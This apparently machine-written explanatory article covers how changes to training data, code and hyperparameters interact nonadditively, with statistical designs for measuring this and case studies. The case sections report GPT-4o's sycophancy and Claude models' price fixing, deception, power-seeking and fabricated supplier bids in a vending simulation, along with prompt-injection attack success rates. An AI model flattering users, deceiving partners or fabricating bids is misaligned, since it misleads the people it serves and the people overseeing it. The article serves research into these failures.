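# Nonadditive Interactions Among Changes to Training Data, Code and Hyperparameters

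## What does it mean for training changes to interact?

Changes to the training of an AI model interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Developers produce a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with a training pipeline made up of data, code and settings. They revise all three constantly. Interactions matter because developers often test each revision by itself, then release a model that contains many revisions.

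Training usually proceeds in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge amount of writing, and it gains most of its knowledge this way. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers from people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together are called post-training.

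A change can enter at any of these points. Adding last year's web pages to the pretraining text is a data change. Rewriting the routine that groups fine-tuning examples into batches is a code change. Raising the weight of one reward signal in reinforcement learning changes a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose before training starts. The learning rate, which controls how far the model's parameters move at each step, is another hyperparameter. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, explains that engineers often test many minor adjustments independently, combine them into one model, and evaluate that model for launch. It is unclear how much the separate tests reveal about the combined model.

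The idea that training changes interact is older than today's language models. In the 2014 workshop paper *Machine Learning*, Sculley, Davydov and colleagues at Google called it the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Their example was a model that makes predictions from many input features. If the distribution of one feature shifts, the model may change the weight it puts on all the others, and adding or removing a feature can have the same effect. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues, much the same group, restated the principle in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* and said that it also applies to hyperparameters, sampling methods, data selection and "essentially every other possible tweak".

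Neither paper provides experimental evidence for the principle. It comes from years of running live systems and doesn't specify the size of the effect, so "everything" might change by ten percentage points or by a hundredth of one. Making the principle measurable requires a definition.

### The four rates

Pick one behavior, say the share of replies in which a model gives dangerous medical advice. The baseline is the pipeline, and the model it produces, before the changes under study. Write $Y_{00}$ for the rate at baseline, $Y_{10}$ for the rate with change A only, $Y_{01}$ with change B only, and $Y_{11}$ with both. The standalone effect of A is $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$, and that of B is $Y_{01} - Y_{00}$. The interaction is whatever part of the joint effect those two leave unexplained:

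$$I = (Y_{11} - Y_{00}) - [(Y_{10} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{01} - Y_{00})] = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

If $I$ is zero, the changes are additive. Epidemiologists use the same expression for two exposures that affect the risk of a disease, and VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give it in this form. It also rearranges into something more telling:

$$I = (Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$$

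The interaction $I$ is the effect of A with B already in place, minus the effect of A on the baseline. When $I$ is large, testing A on the old pipeline gives a misleading estimate of its effect in the pipeline that ships, which also includes B.

Suppose the bad behavior occurs in 4% of replies at baseline and in 6% with either change alone. Each change alone adds 2 percentage points, so additivity predicts 8% with both. If the rate with both is instead 15%, the interaction is $I = 15 - 6 - 6 + 4 = 7$ points. The table compares this case with the other patterns that four such rates can form.

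| Pattern | Baseline | A only | B only | Both | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 0 |
| Reinforcing | 4% | 6% | 6% | 15% | +7 |
| Cancelling | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | −2 |
| Sign-reversing | 4% | 3% | 6% | 9% | +4 |

In the reinforcing row, the two changes have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the cancelling row, the combined effect is smaller than that sum because A adds nothing once B is in place. This can happen when both changes provide the same benefit. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), an experiment on small language models, uses "interaction" only for cases where one change alters how well another works, and mentions shared benefits separately. The formula doesn't make this distinction, so redundant changes also give a nonzero $I$.

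The sign-reversing row is awkward for a reviewer because change A looks like a safety improvement on the baseline, where it lowers the rate from 4% to 3%, but raises the rate from 6% to 9% when B is present. Sculley and colleagues describe a situation that could produce this reversal. A model has learned to compensate for a calibration error in one of its input signals. Correcting the error would help a model that had never adapted to it, but it can do sudden damage in the live system.

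Suppose the developer will not release a model that misbehaves in more than 7% of replies. Each change passes on its own, at 6%, but the additive pair fails at 8%, even though the interaction is exactly zero. Whether changes interact is therefore a separate question from whether their combination is acceptable, and a reassuring answer to one does not guarantee a reassuring answer to the other.

### The scale decides what counts as additive

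The forecast of 8% came from adding percentage points, but adding changes in the logarithm of the odds would also be reasonable. The odds are the share of bad replies divided by the share of good ones, so a rate of 4% corresponds to odds of 0.0417 and a rate of 6% to odds of 0.0638. Each change therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.53, which adds about 0.43 to their logarithm. Applying both changes this way gives forecast odds of 0.0978, a rate of about 8.9%. If each change instead multiplies the rate by 1.5, the forecast is 9%.

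Suppose the combined model then shows 8.5%. The changes reinforce each other by half a point if we measure their effects in percentage points, but they partly cancel if we use log-odds, and both calculations are correct.

Real data can also show reinforcement on one scale and cancellation on another. VanderWeele and Knol give an example in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only, and 4.5% with both. Adding the two effects predicts a risk of about 1.5% with both, so asbestos and smoking reinforce each other strongly on the additive scale, with an interaction of about 3 percentage points. Multiplying the two risk ratios predicts about 5.8%, which is more than the observed 4.5%, so the effects partly cancel on the multiplicative scale.

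They also conclude that if two exposures both have some effect, they must interact on at least one scale, because effects that are additive in differences can't also be additive in ratios. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) makes the same point about medical trials that test two treatments at once. This makes "Changing Anything Changes Everything" a somewhat weaker claim, since any two training changes that each have an effect will interact on at least one scale. It is more useful to know how large the interaction is on the scale that matters for the decision.

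Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects add. However, an interaction that reverses the direction of an average effect is never removable. Their example comes from a large British cohort, in which one type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight and a lower risk among obese women (relative risks of 1.54 and 0.67, compared with women who had never used it). Similarly, if a training change reduces a bad behavior in one pipeline and increases it in another, a reviewer can conclude that there is an interaction without first deciding which scale to use.

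For everything else, the choice of scale has to depend on the decision being made, and safety limits are normally set as plain rates: at most 7% of replies, or at most one failure in ten thousand attempts. Test results are usually reported as rates too. Kaplan (2026) observes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that most work on unintended shifts in model behavior reports single summary rates. Rates suit safety limits better than log-odds because they directly give the number of bad replies people receive. A model that misbehaves in 8% of a million replies has produced 80,000 bad ones. Berrington de González and Cox make a similar argument in public health, where differences in probability translate directly into numbers of people at risk. This view had become a consensus in epidemiology by 2007, according to the STROBE reporting guideline, which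 Thompson and Zhao (2020) quote in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*.

Removing asbestos prevents far more lung cancers, in absolute terms, among smokers than among non-smokers, because smokers start from a much higher risk. Ranking the two groups by relative risk would wrongly give non-smokers priority for removal, since asbestos multiplies their risk by about 6 and smokers' risk by under 5.

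The other scales are still useful. Adding percentage points can predict impossible rates. If two changes each raise a rate from 4% to 60%, the predicted combined rate is 116%, whereas adding log-odds gives 98%. Ratios can also describe a mechanism better. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, grants that plain rates suit public health but prefers a multiplicative model for its own subject, where early risk factors create a vulnerable group and later ones act on that group. Training pipelines also have stages, so a multiplicative model may suit them too. Research on training efficiency already uses ratios. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures improvements by how many times more computation the older design would need for equal performance. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a factor of 21.7, but the combined improvements delivered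 7.9, which is a cancelling interaction by that field's convention.

A relative limit, such as "no more than one and a half times the previous model's rate", would also call for ratios. But a limit may apply to the plain rate even when the changes multiply that rate. Suppose a rare failure has a baseline rate of 0.1%, and either of two changes alone triples it to 0.3%. Adding the two increases predicts a rate of 0.5% with both changes, while multiplying predicts 0.9%. Over a million replies, that is 5,000 failures versus 9,000. If the changes multiply, a reviewer who adds percentage points would underestimate the rate by nearly half, even though each change triples the rate with or without the other.

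### How harmless changes become harmful together

There are three routes from "harmless alone" to "harmful together", and only one of them requires an interaction.

In the earlier example with the 7% limit, two visible effects add up to more than the limit allows. The baseline is 4%, which leaves a tolerance of 3 percentage points, where tolerance means the largest shift that the reviewer will accept. Each change uses 2 points, so together they use 4. The measurements and the assumption of additivity are both correct, but the reviewer has checked each change against the full tolerance separately. The reviewer could easily avoid this error by keeping a running total of the shifts.

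A running total fails when the individual effects are too small to detect. Under the standard formula that Walter and Belo give, an 80% chance of telling 4% from 6% at the usual 5% significance threshold requires about 1,860 replies from each model. With 500 replies per model, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.7 points, so testers would quite often find no significant change even when the rate had risen by half, from 4% to 6%.

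If there are twenty changes instead of two, and each adds 0.2 points, together they raise the rate from 4% to 8%. Around 550 replies per model would be enough to detect that combined increase, but detecting the effect of any one change would take about 154,000. None of the twenty individual tests detects an effect, so the recorded effects total zero, yet the model with all twenty changes exceeds its limit.

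Kaplan raises the same difficulty with a smaller shift. If a study reports that a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, it is hard to tell whether the change is real, because models answer differently each time and the AI judge that grades them makes mistakes. By the formula above, that comparison needs roughly 4,000 answers per model, even before accounting for the judge's errors. Kaplan's method reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points, which is good by the standards of the field, but it would still miss all twenty of the changes in the example. One of its rules is therefore that a finding of "no change" must state how large a change could have gone undetected. A reviewer with twenty such bounds could at least add them up to see how bad the total might be.

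Better statistics help to a degree. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analyzing the difference on each one. By his formula, if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and similar error, this halves the variance of the comparison and the number of questions needed. Related questions increase the error. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent. None of these methods reduces seed noise, the variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed. More questions measure one trained model more precisely, but that model may not be typical of what its pipeline produces.

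The toxicology paper *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish* reports that a mixture of estrogenic chemicals produced an effect of more than 50%, although each was at a concentration with no detectable effect on its own. The result matched an additive model, but that model adds doses rather than responses. It treats each chemical as a diluted form of the others, and the response to the total dose can rise steeply. Applying the formula for $I$ to the responses would therefore give a large interaction, even though there is none in terms of dose. The analogy to training changes is loose, but it suggests that a change with no detectable effect on its own may still contribute to a combined effect.

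The remaining case is true interaction, where the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects when both are measured on the scale used for the limit. In the invented example, this is the jump to 15%, which nobody could have predicted by adding up the 2-point effects.

Kaplan reports a real case with a similar structure, although one of its two factors is a setting chosen when the model is used, not a training change. The experiment fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice, and varied the share of the advice that was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training set was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model with the same parameters gave steadily worse answers as the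 harmful share rose. $I$ measures this difference between the data's effect with reasoning on and its effect with reasoning off. A reviewer who tested the data change only with reasoning on would have approved it, but Kaplan notes that operators do shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money.

Larger and more careful tests of single changes would reveal effects that add up to more than a limit allows and, eventually, effects too small to distinguish from noise at first. They would not reveal an interaction at any sample size, because $Y_{11}$ is the rate for a model with both changes, and none of those tests includes one. Measuring an interaction requires training the combined model or running a factorial experiment, which trains models with planned combinations of the changes. Even then, the estimate is less precise than that of a standalone effect because it includes sampling error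 from four rates instead of two. With 500 replies from each model in the additive example, the margin of error on $I$ is about 4 points, which is wider than the whole tolerance.

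## What have AI companies reported about training changes that went wrong?

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is probably the best-known case of a company blaming a problem on a combination of training changes. The update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged a week later that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

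### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, changes involving memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations) and newer data. The feedback change added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

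An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose a model can answer a question candidly or flatteringly, and the primary reward signal scores the candid answer 1 point higher. Two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. With either new signal alone, the candid answer still scores 0.4 points higher overall, and training keeps favoring it. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training favors it instead. The scores add, but the rate of flattery shows a large interaction because the model's behavior flips only when both signals are present. It is unclear how well this example fits GPT-4o, because OpenAI names only one new reward signal and doesn't explain how memory or fresher data would have weakened the primary one.

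Before launch, OpenAI tested the combined model with automated evaluations of skills such as math and coding, safety evaluations that focused mostly on malicious users, and an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

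In a New York Times investigation based on more than 40 interviews, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and narrowed them down to a handful. Users preferred one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate people, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI, however, maintains that its hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy.

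OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. The restored version dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. The April changes can therefore explain only the increase in sycophancy over that version.

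### Was it an interaction?

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" once they were combined, but it published no ablation (an experiment that removes or alters one part of a pipeline to measure its effect). There is also no public evidence that the changes were harmless on their own. They had looked beneficial on OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so any one of them could have made the model more flattering without anybody noticing.

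A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, also acknowledged this mistake in a public question-and-answer session, covered in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams examining HH found one cause, which was that training had put too much weight on conversations that users liked.

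Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, also points mainly to the feedback signal. He suspects that it was too easy to over-optimize, so training could keep raising the score without improving the answers. In his view, reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. If he is right, the feedback signal could have caused most of the shift by itself. But small effects could also have added up, or the changes could have interacted.

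To separate these explanations, OpenAI would need to measure sycophancy in the previous model, in models with only one of the changes each, and in the fully updated model. The table uses invented rates, with 10% sycophantic replies before the update and 40% after it.

| Explanation | Feedback only | Memory only | Fresher data only | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
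| One dominant cause | 38% | 11% | 11% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Small effects that add up | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Interaction | 12% | 12% | 12% | 6 points | 30 points |

Removing only the feedback signal from the full update would not show whether the signal was the dominant cause or part of an interaction. If it was the dominant cause, the rate would fall from 40% to 12%. If the harm came from an interaction that depends on the signal, the rate could fall to about 14%, because memory and fresher data would add only 2 points each. Engineers would see almost the same recovery and could reasonably blame the signal in both cases, even though in the second it does little harm alone. OpenAI's two explanations may therefore both be right. If the changes instead had small additive effects, removing the signal would lower the rate only to 30%.

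In practice, the experiment would need several training runs per model, so that random variation between seeds wasn't mistaken for an effect. Memory would also be hard to test, because its influence depends on what ChatGPT has stored about each user. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Lambert points out that testing such features would require simulated users covering the whole range of normal use, which is almost impossible.

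The lack of a sycophancy test explains why OpenAI released the model, but not why the model became sycophantic, so it is compatible with every row of the table. Lambert argues that OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it expanded its evaluations. The company's remedies mostly address this gap. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations, let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics look good, and let some volunteers try models early. None of these remedies involves measuring how training changes combine.

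OpenAI later published firmer evidence about another problem, its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which it traced to a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The company compared how this signal scored different answers to the same problem, and in 76.2% of the datasets it favored answers that mentioned the creatures, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. A similar comparison of the thumbs signal's scores for flattering and candid answers could show which kind it favored, but not whether its effect was strong enough to change the model without the other updates. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company both removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later decline in goblin mentions wouldn't show how much each step had helped.

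### Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to cheat or exploit it. The company dropped this training for Opus 4.8 because it found that the training had contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports this in a short passage about Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business.

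Andon Labs, which runs the test, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 behaved better in the simulation than Opus 4.7 but made less money. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, though less often than earlier models, and the testers found none of the other deceptive or power-seeking behavior they had seen in Opus 4.7. But it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

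The missing training may explain only part of the lost income. When Andon Labs lowered the reasoning-effort setting from "Max" to "High", Opus 4.8 did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. The testers suspect that long reasoning filled the model's working context, which made it condense its history more often and so forget more.

Opus 4.8 was also more honest in other tests. It was the first Claude model never to misreport flawed results in an evaluation designed to catch this, and in another it was overconfident a tenth as often as Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this improvement came from removing the business training.

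Resistance to prompt injection mostly got worse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or web page, that the model reads while doing a task. The table gives the system card's attack success rates for both models with extended reasoning on and Anthropic's additional safeguards off.

| Setting | Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Success within 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% |
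| Coding | Success on one attempt | 2.34% | 7.03% |
| Computer use | Success on one attempt | 0.46% | 7.14% |
| Browser use | Share of all attempts | 40.0% | 31.5% |

The browser result points the other way, but that comparison favors Opus 4.8, because professional testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7.

Anthropic links the dropped business training to the model's weakness against scammers and in negotiation, but not to prompt injection. The commentator thezvi makes that connection in *Claude Opus 4.8*, where he "strongly" suspects that a model without practice against adversarial agents will be easier to trick in general. This is plausible, since prompt injection is also an adversarial trick. However, Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for an attack less often, so the new model may just be less suspicious, for reasons unrelated to the business training.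 The two releases differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle which explanation is right, but training Opus 4.8 again with the dropped component restored would help.

If thezvi is right, one component affected business performance, honesty and resistance to attack, which would not by itself be an interaction. It would have been an interaction if, for example, the business training had caused more dishonesty with some other part of the pipeline than without that part. The case still matters to anyone reviewing changes separately, because a test of business skills alone would have made this training look like an improvement.

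Anthropic said it was working on training to improve business skills without the misconduct. Later results suggest this is difficult. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next model, Claude Fable 5, as a step back toward the earlier deceptive behavior. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record in a competitive version of the simulation, with a mean final balance of $11,182, while fabricating supplier bids.

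### Overlapping faults outside training

Simultaneous faults are hard to tell apart even when nobody has retrained the model. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the trained models degraded Claude's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes Anthropic's post-mortem. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, a server misconfiguration corrupted the output of three models, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Because each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, user complaints didn't point to any single cause.

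Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three product changes, again outside training. One was a system prompt instruction to keep replies short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic says it hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". When engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. In the notation used earlier, this test measures $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$, the instruction's effect with the other changes in place. Without $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$, its effect on the old prompt, the drop doesn't establish that the combination caused the harm.

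Another of the three changes did interact with an unrelated change. Anthropic meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version customers used. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

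## Why do ordinary ablations miss interactions?

A single ablation can't reveal an interaction, because it compares only two models and measuring an interaction takes four. The meaning of the result depends on which two models engineers choose to compare.

### What each design estimates

The usual approach is to test one change at a time from the baseline. For change A, this measures $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$, its standalone effect. A leave-one-out test instead compares a model trained with every change to one trained with all but one of them. If there are only two changes, leaving out A measures $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$, the effect of A when B is already in place. The earlier sign-reversing example shows how much these two effects can differ.

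| Rate of bad replies | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 4% | 6% |
| With A | 3% | 9% |

A improves performance by 1 point when tested from the baseline but worsens it by 3 points in the leave-one-out test. Each result is correct for the pipeline in which it was measured.

Leave-one-out tests come closer to the model that ships, but they can miss changes whose effects overlap. Suppose change A or change B alone raises the rate from 4% to 15%, and both together also give 15%. Removing either one leaves the rate at 15%, so leave-one-out tests would show no effect from either change, even though the rate has nearly quadrupled. Testing each change separately from the baseline would reveal both effects.

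In sequential acceptance, engineers test each change on top of those they have already kept. The measured effects add up exactly to the joint effect, because the last step measures the full combination. But which change gets blamed, and which model ships, depends on the order of testing. With the rates in the table above and a limit of 7%, if engineers test A first, it passes at 3%, and they then reject B because it raises the rate to 9%. If they test B first, it passes at 6%, and they reject A.

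Sequential acceptance also allows drift. If reviewers compare each model only with the previous one and accept any rise of up to 3 points, ten rises of 2 points will take the rate from 4% to 24%, and every model will pass. Reviewers would prevent this by also comparing every model with the original baseline.

A factorial experiment trains all four models, so it measures both of A's effects, −1 and +3 points, and therefore the interaction. It also gives A's average effect, which is +1 point here and describes neither pipeline well.

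### The number of runs for twenty changes

Testing every combination of two changes takes four models, and each further change doubles that number. The table shows how many training runs different designs require for 20 changes, assuming one run per model.

| Models trained | Runs | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and each change alone | 21 | Standalone effects |
| Full combination and each leave-one-out model | 21 | Effect of each change with the other 19 present |
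| Baseline, each change alone and every pair | 211 | Standalone effects and the interaction within each pair |
| Every combination | 1,048,576 | All effects and interactions |

Running both 21-run designs takes 42 runs and can reveal some interactions. If a change has one effect alone and a different effect when the other 19 are present, it must interact with at least one of them. The comparison doesn't identify which ones, though, and interactions in opposite directions can cancel out and go undetected.

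Testing all 190 pairs shows which pairs of changes interact but can miss an interaction that needs three changes. In the invented reward example from the GPT-4o case, two new signals worth 0.6 points each outweighed a 1-point preference for candid answers. If each signal were worth 0.4 points, any two would add up to 0.8 and the model would stay candid, but three would add up to 1.2 and make it flatter people. All 211 models would look harmless because none of them combines three changes.

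### Fractional designs and aliasing

A fractional factorial experiment saves runs by training only a balanced selection of the combinations, but this causes aliasing, where certain effects can't be distinguished from each other. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives an extreme case in which chemists run a reaction either at 250° with 1.0% catalyst or at 200° with 1.5%. Temperature and catalyst always change together, so no analysis can separate their effects on the yield. Comparing two successive releases of a model has the same problem.

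Real fractional designs mix effects less crudely. Suppose there are three changes, A, B and C, and a budget for four of the eight possible models. A has no effect, while B and C are the reinforcing pair from earlier, with 4% bad replies at baseline, 6% with either one alone and 15% with both.

| Model | Rate of bad replies |
|---|---|
| A only | 4% |
| B only | 6% |
| C only | 6% |
| A, B and C | 15% |

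The two models with A average 9.5%, and the two without it average 6%. A therefore appears to add 3.5 points, although it does nothing. The only model with both B and C also contains A, so half of their 7-point interaction shows up as an effect of A. Repeating the four runs with new seeds would only make engineers more confident in the wrong number. The four models they skipped (the baseline and the three pairs) would give an estimate of −3.5 points for A. Averaging the two estimates gives the correct value, zero, but requires training all eight models.

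When testing more changes, designers can partly choose which effects they mix. *Fractional factorial designs*, a set of lecture notes, describes an experiment on manufacturing springs that tested five factors in 16 runs instead of 32. Those 16 runs can't distinguish the interaction between heating temperature and heating time from the interaction between transfer time and hold-down time. The experiment on small language models in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* also used 16 of 32 combinations, but its design mixes each two-way interaction with a three-way one. This design is better if three-way interactions are usually small.

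With twenty changes, even a fractional design needs at least 211 runs to separately estimate the 20 average effects, the 190 two-way interactions and the overall average. The smallest standard fraction that can do this has 512 runs. It is still a much better experiment than running each of the 211 models in the earlier table once, because every estimate uses all 512 runs instead of two or four.

### The noise penalty

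Interactions are also harder to measure than average effects, even with no aliasing. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the measured rate between training runs of the same pipeline, and suppose that engineers split $N$ runs evenly over the four cells of a 2×2 table. The average effect of A compares $N/2$ runs that have A with $N/2$ that don't, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{N/2} + \frac{s^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

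The interaction combines four averages, each from only $N/4$ runs, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{4 \cdot \frac{s^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The standard error of an interaction estimate is twice that of an average effect. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, measuring an interaction as large as the average effect with the same relative precision takes 4 times as many runs. If the interaction is half as large, it takes 16 times as many. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, uses this argument to warn researchers against planning a study around an average effect and then searching the same data for interactions.

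For example, suppose $s$ is 1 percentage point. Eight runs give about an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an interaction with the same probability takes 32 runs if the interaction is 2 points and about 128 if it is 1 point. With only eight runs, the chance of detecting the 1-point interaction is 10%. Gelman adds that the estimates that do reach significance in such a study are, on average, more than three times too large. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* includes a medical example in which the required number of participants rises from 664 to 2,656 when the interaction is halved, and to 10,624 when it is halved again.

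In the same experiment, only the half of the runs without B measures A's standalone effect, so the standard error of that effect is $2\sqrt{2}\,s/\sqrt{N}$. Detecting an equally large interaction as reliably then takes twice as many runs, and detecting one half as large takes eight times as many. But engineers who test only A would put all $N$ runs into that one comparison, so the factors would again be 4 and 16.

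The factor of 16 doesn't apply to changes that are harmless alone but very harmful together. It assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, which Gelman offers as a reasonable default for a treatment that works fairly consistently. In Gelman's 2023 follow-up of the same name, the effect in one example is 0 in one group and 40 in the other. The average effect is then 20 and the interaction is 40, so detecting either takes the same number of runs. A change that does nothing alone but a lot of harm alongside B has the same pattern. An interaction this large therefore takes fairly few runs to detect, and ordinary ablations miss it only because nobody trains the model with both changes.

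Interactions can also be hard to detect individually but large in total. If each of the 190 pairs among 20 changes added 0.05 points, the total would be 9.5 points. With $s$ at 1 point, detecting a particular one of these interactions would take about 50,000 training runs.

### How common are interactions in other fields?

Engineers have long assumed that most interactions are small. *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (Li, Sudarsanam and Frey, 2006) checked this against 113 data sets from published experiments. About 41% of the average effects were distinguishable from noise, compared with 11% of the two-way interactions. At that rate, 20 changes would have about 21 such interactions among their 190 pairs.

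The interactions were also concentrated among factors with clear average effects. About a third of pairs interacted when both factors had such an effect, compared with only about 1 in 200 when neither did. But a change can be harmless alone and still have a clear average effect, because the average includes runs with the other change. Suppose the rate of bad replies is 4% at baseline, 4% with either change alone and 14% with both. Each change has no effect alone but raises the rate by 5 points on average. Testing one change at a time would miss this interaction even though it fits the pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that changes that are harmless alone rarely interact.

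A related question in software testing is how many conditions must coincide before a program fails. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. No failure in any of these needed more than six conditions. For the NASA system, *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that a single condition triggered 67% of failures, two or fewer triggered 93%, and three or fewer 98%.

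NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. It makes thorough testing possible with far fewer tests, because each test covers many pairs of settings. A program with 20 inputs and 10 possible values for each has $10^{20}$ combinations, but 180 tests can cover every pair of values. If 20 training changes can each be on or off, eight training runs are enough to include every pair of changes in all four on/off states.

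Engineers would learn much less about a model from those eight runs than they would about a program. A software test usually passes or fails, so the tester can notice a faulty pair and rerun the program to find the cause. A training run gives a noisy rate, and each of the eight models would contain many of the changes. Engineers would notice if one pair made training crash, but probably not if it raised the rate of bad replies by 2 points. Even if they noticed the increase, they would have trouble finding the pair that caused it.

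The software figures may not carry over to training for other reasons too. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limit their conclusion to software whose variables take a few discrete values and whose behavior doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Learning rates are continuous, and training is a long sequence in which each update depends on all the earlier ones. The data may also undercount complicated failures, since only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and simple causes are presumably easier to document. Even taken at face value, the NASA figures don't support testing one thing at a time, because a third of the failures needed at least two conditions.

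The engineering figures come from experiments that mostly measured the outcome the engineers were trying to improve, such as the strength of a part. A safety reviewer cares about side effects, which the people who chose the training changes may never have measured. I expect the general pattern of many small interactions and a few large ones to hold, but the 11% figure is too weak a basis for a safety argument.

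### Leave-one-out tests in ScaleRL

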